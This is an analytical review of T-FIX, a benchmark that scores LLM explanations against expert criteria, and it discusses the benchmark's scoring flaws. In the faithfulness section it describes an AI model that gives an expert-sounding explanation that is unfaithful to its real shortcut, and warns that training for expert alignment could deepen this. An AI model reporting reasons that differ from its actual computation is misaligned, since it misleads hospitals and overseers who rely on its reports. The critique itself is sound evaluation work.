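OpenAI's o3 deep research, an AI tool that searches and summarises literature, drafted the lists. Ten experts (five surgeons and clinicians, three cosmologists and two psychologists) then corrected them, leaving about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but reviewers of a finished list may also spot a wrong item more easily than a missing one. Criteria drafted by an LLM may also resemble what other LLMs write, which would raise those LLMs' scores. Asking a few experts to write their own lists before seeing the draft would show how much it influenced them.

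Criteria written in plain language capture some knowledge that FIX lost. One surgical criterion covers the cystic duct and cystic artery, which FIX's labels left out. The supernova criteria include how fast an object brightens and fades and how long the event lasts.

The latest revision calls the evaluation "personalizable" because a user can replace any criterion without changing the rest of the method. A surgeon who disagrees with a colleague about which landmarks matter could score explanations against a different list. The team's experts reached consensus, so the experiments did not test how much scores change when experts disagree.

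### From a paragraph to a score

An evaluator LLM, normally GPT-5-mini, marks each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact, merging any repeats.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. On average about 23% of claims fail this check.
3. For each criterion, it collects the related claims into a group and rates the group's match with the criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim can belong to several groups.
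4. Each claim takes the highest score among its groups. Discarded claims, and claims that belong to no group, score 0.

The overall score for an explanation with n claims is the average:

T-FIXscore = (ClaimAlign(1) + ClaimAlign(2) + … + ClaimAlign(n)) / n

The team originally scored each claim alone, but its experts objected that some criteria need several facts at once. SIRS, a checklist for inflammation throughout the body, for example, requires at least two abnormal signs, such as a temperature above 38 °C and a heart rate above 90. The team also tried a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but the evaluator's scores were unstable and nobody could say how 0.4 differed from 0.6.

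Suppose a model predicts sepsis for an invented 71-year-old patient and gives five reasons:

| Claim | Evaluator's decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 38.9 °C | Complete match with SIRS, together with the heart rate | 1 |
| The heart rate is 112 | Complete match with SIRS, together with the temperature | 1 |
| Advanced age is a risk factor | Partial match with the age criterion, as it omits the threshold of 65 | 0.5 |
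| The patient received an anti-nausea drug | Matches no criterion | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Discarded, as it isn't in the record | 0 |

The total is 2.5 and the score is 0.5. Heart rate is also partly relevant to the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. The heart rate claim might score only 0.5 on that criterion, but it keeps the 1 from SIRS. The method takes the highest score instead of an average so that a loose connection to a second criterion doesn't count against a claim that fully supports the first.

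If the model deletes the last three claims, its score rises to 1. It would also score 1 if its only claim were that the patient is 71 and that sepsis progresses faster and kills more often from the age of 65. Yet that claim addresses only one of the nine criteria, and no clinician would diagnose sepsis from age alone. T-FIX measures only how relevant the model's claims are to experts, so it doesn't penalize omissions, whereas FIX gives 0 to every pixel that a method leaves out. This mattered less in the team's experiments because the instructions asked for three to five sentences. A second score for the share of applicable criteria that an explanation covers would penalize omissions.

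Repeating a claim can also raise the score if the repeats aren't merged in the first step. Adding two rewordings of the temperature claim to the original five claims would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.64. The published instructions for that step don't include merging repeats, and the cardiac experts noticed two nearly identical claims about the regularity of a heart rhythm.

The formula doesn't include the true outcome. If the invented patient turns out to have flu, the prediction was wrong, but the explanation's score stays the same. In the real data, too, GPT-5-mini scored 0.891 on supernovae, the highest of any model on that task, while identifying only 19.1% of the objects correctly. Random guessing among the 14 classes would get about 7%.

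### The scores

In January 2026 the team tested six models that their makers have since superseded. It asked each model for explanations in four ways, which produced 16,800 explanations and cost about $1,500 in total. For comparison, the team cites a study by Kutbi, Abou-Bakr and Haidar (2025) in which seven physicians annotated 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses.

| Task | Criteria | Highest score | Model with the highest score | Lowest score |
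|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 18 | 0.916 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.655 |
| Mass maps | 6 | 0.907 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.626 |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.898 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.641 |
| Supernovae | 7 | 0.891 | GPT-5-mini | 0.537 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.772 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.506 |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.675 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.221 |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.562 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.300 |

More elaborate prompts didn't reliably raise scores. The simplest prompt, which asked for an answer and a few sentences of explanation, scored highest in 22 of the 42 combinations of model and task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning scored highest in 15, asking the model to question itself in three, and asking it to break the problem into subquestions in two. Self-questioning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's emotion score from 0.888 to 0.655. The drop may not reflect worse reasoning, because a paragraph of questions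 and doubts probably contains more sentences that match no criterion, and each of those lowers the average.

The criteria differ in how easy they are to satisfy, so the table's higher scores for emotion than for sepsis don't necessarily mean that LLMs explain emotions better. One emotion criterion is whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which almost any remark about a comment's mood will touch on. The sepsis criteria have numerical thresholds, and an explanation that omits the number may get only half marks.

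The sepsis criteria also describe only signs of danger, although half of the 100 patients are not at high risk. The right explanation for a healthy patient is that the temperature, heart rate and blood pressure are normal, but under the team's definitions, a claim that contradicts a criterion counts as no match. In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator gave 0 to the claim that an object's brightness shows no clear periodicity, although an astronomer could use that to rule out a pulsating star. If the explanation for every correct "no" scored 0, a model that judged all the sepsis patients correctly could score at most 0.5. The best result is slightly higher, so either some of these explanations earned credit or the model wrongly predicted sepsis for some healthy patients. Separate scores for the two halves of the dataset would show how much of the low result comes from the criteria.

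The cardiac task has a different problem, because its labels record signs of serious deterioration rather than cardiac arrests. A patient counts as a "yes" if at least three of four vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen level, leave their normal range within a two-minute window, even if the heart never stops. The model also receives the two-minute trace, which has 60,000 measurements, as a single picture. In a graph 1,200 pixels wide, a tenth of a second takes up one pixel, and several of the criteria concern changes in the trace on about that scale. A faithful explanation, limited to what is visible in the picture, would contain little about those changes.

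### Checking the evaluator

To validate the marking, six team members checked 35 explanations, five per task, containing 295 claims in total. They were PhD students in machine learning trained by the domain experts, and two of them checked each explanation. The team reports moderate to substantial agreement. Five explanations per task are enough to reveal gross failures, but too few to estimate the error rate on any one task very precisely.

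The experts themselves reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each dataset and largely agreed with the evaluator's ratings. They weren't independent judges, however, because the team had revised the evaluator's instructions with them until they were satisfied. Their specific complaints are more informative than their general approval:

- The emotion experts found that the evaluator was too generous with claims about pleasantness and intensity, so the scores of about 0.9 on that task may be too high.
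- The surgeons found explanations that mentioned tissues or structures that weren't in the image. The second step should remove such claims, but only if the evaluator can read the image better than the model that wrote the explanation.
- The sepsis experts said that real diagnosis is more flexible than rigid scoring systems, and that a risk factor for sepsis is not the same as a sign of it.

GPT-5-mini was both the evaluator and one of the six models tested, so it may have given higher scores to explanations in its own style. The team repeated the marking with two other evaluators on one dataset per field and reports that rankings and score ranges stayed consistent, which reduces this concern.

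### Do accurate models reason like experts?

The team also tested whether models answered correctly more often when their explanations scored higher. Most of the correlations were weak or statistically insignificant. The team infers that "today's high-performing LLMs do not appear to rely on expert reasoning".

That doesn't follow, because a model that reasoned like an expert on every example would score close to 1 every time, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate with anything. The test also assumes that expert reasoning reliably leads to the right answer. If two patients arrive with the same fever and fast heart rate but only one develops sepsis, an expert would give the same explanation for both and be wrong about one.

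The team calculated that, with 100 examples, its test had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, but only a 52% chance for 0.2 and 17% for 0.1. Errors in the marking make small effects even harder to detect. If half the variation in the scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. The test is therefore decent evidence against a strong relationship but only weak evidence against a modest one.

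The paper's narrower conclusion, that high performance on a task doesn't imply expert-aligned explanations, does hold up. The supernova result shows that expert-aligned explanations don't imply high performance either. But neither finding is about what a model relies on, because T-FIX evaluates only what the model writes.

### Faithfulness

This is the main objection to both benchmarks. An explanation can agree with experts without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Imagine that nurses take more measurements from patients who look ill, and that a model has learned to predict sepsis from the number of entries in the record. Asked to explain itself, it could write any of the following:

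| Explanation | Plausible to an ordinary reader | Expert-aligned | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and a fast heart rate meet two SIRS criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patient received an anti-nausea drug, so must be very ill | Perhaps | No | No |
| The record has an unusually large number of entries | Perhaps not | No | Yes |

The first explanation would score 1 on T-FIX and the third would score 0. But the third would be the most useful to a hospital, because it shows that the model may fail wherever nurses follow a different routine.

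*T-FIX* cites earlier work on this distinction, including a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg on how to define and evaluate faithfulness, and a 2024 paper by Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju that contrasts it with plausibility. In the second step of the method, the evaluator is given only the input, the prediction and the claim. It can judge whether the claim would be a good reason for the prediction, but not whether it was the model's reason. The step therefore doesn't test faithfulness, even though *T-FIX* describes it as keeping only claims that explain why the model made its prediction.

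The FIX team asked entrants to leave FIXScore out of their training, but T-FIX suggests that future work could train LLMs to write explanations with strong expert alignment. Such training would make the problem worse, because the easiest way for a model to learn this is to change what it writes without changing how it makes predictions. The hospital would then always get the first explanation in the table and would lose its best chance of noticing the third.

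A second form of the objection is that a model may be right for reasons that experts don't know yet. The mass-map task is partly meant to reveal such reasons, but an explanation that described a real, unknown pattern in the maps would match none of the six criteria and score 0, as would one that described an accident of the simulation. When a model is accurate but its explanations score low, the score doesn't show whether the model has made a discovery or used a spurious shortcut, though it can at least be used to find the cases that an expert should look at.

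The team replies that plausibility and faithfulness are necessary but insufficient, and that expert alignment is a separate dimension to be measured alongside them. In its example, two models correctly predict sepsis. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, while the other cites a temperature of 102 °F, a fast heart rate and SIRS. Both explanations might pass a test of faithfulness alone, but a clinician could check only the second against accepted medical knowledge. This is a good argument for measuring expert alignment. But because expert alignment is separate from faithfulness, the team can't use it by itself to show how models reason, though it does so when it interprets the correlations with accuracy.

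The two kinds of test would be fairly easy to combine for sepsis, where the input is a text record. If a model cites a fever, a researcher can change the temperature to a normal value and see whether the predicted risk falls. Claims that fail this test could score 0, however well they match the criteria. A single change wouldn't always be conclusive, since the model might still predict sepsis from the remaining signs. But if changing a cited sign never affects the prediction across many patients, the model probably isn't using it.

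Wong's group also works on models whose explanations are part of their design. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu, Gatti, Jain and Wong, 2025) describes neural networks that learn groups of features along with the task and attribute their predictions to those groups. *T-FIX* cites it as an attempt to relate voids and clusters to the two cosmological numbers. If a network computes its answer from such groups, a high FIXScore for them is evidence about the model itself.

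The certified guarantees that Wong proposed in his 2025 talk are another way to address faithfulness. One could guarantee, for example, that a prediction will stay the same however the features outside the explanation change. Even then, the explanation could use features that no expert recognises. An LLM's written paragraph has no such guarantee and no built-in link to the computation, so the faithfulness of the explanations that T-FIX scores has to be tested separately.
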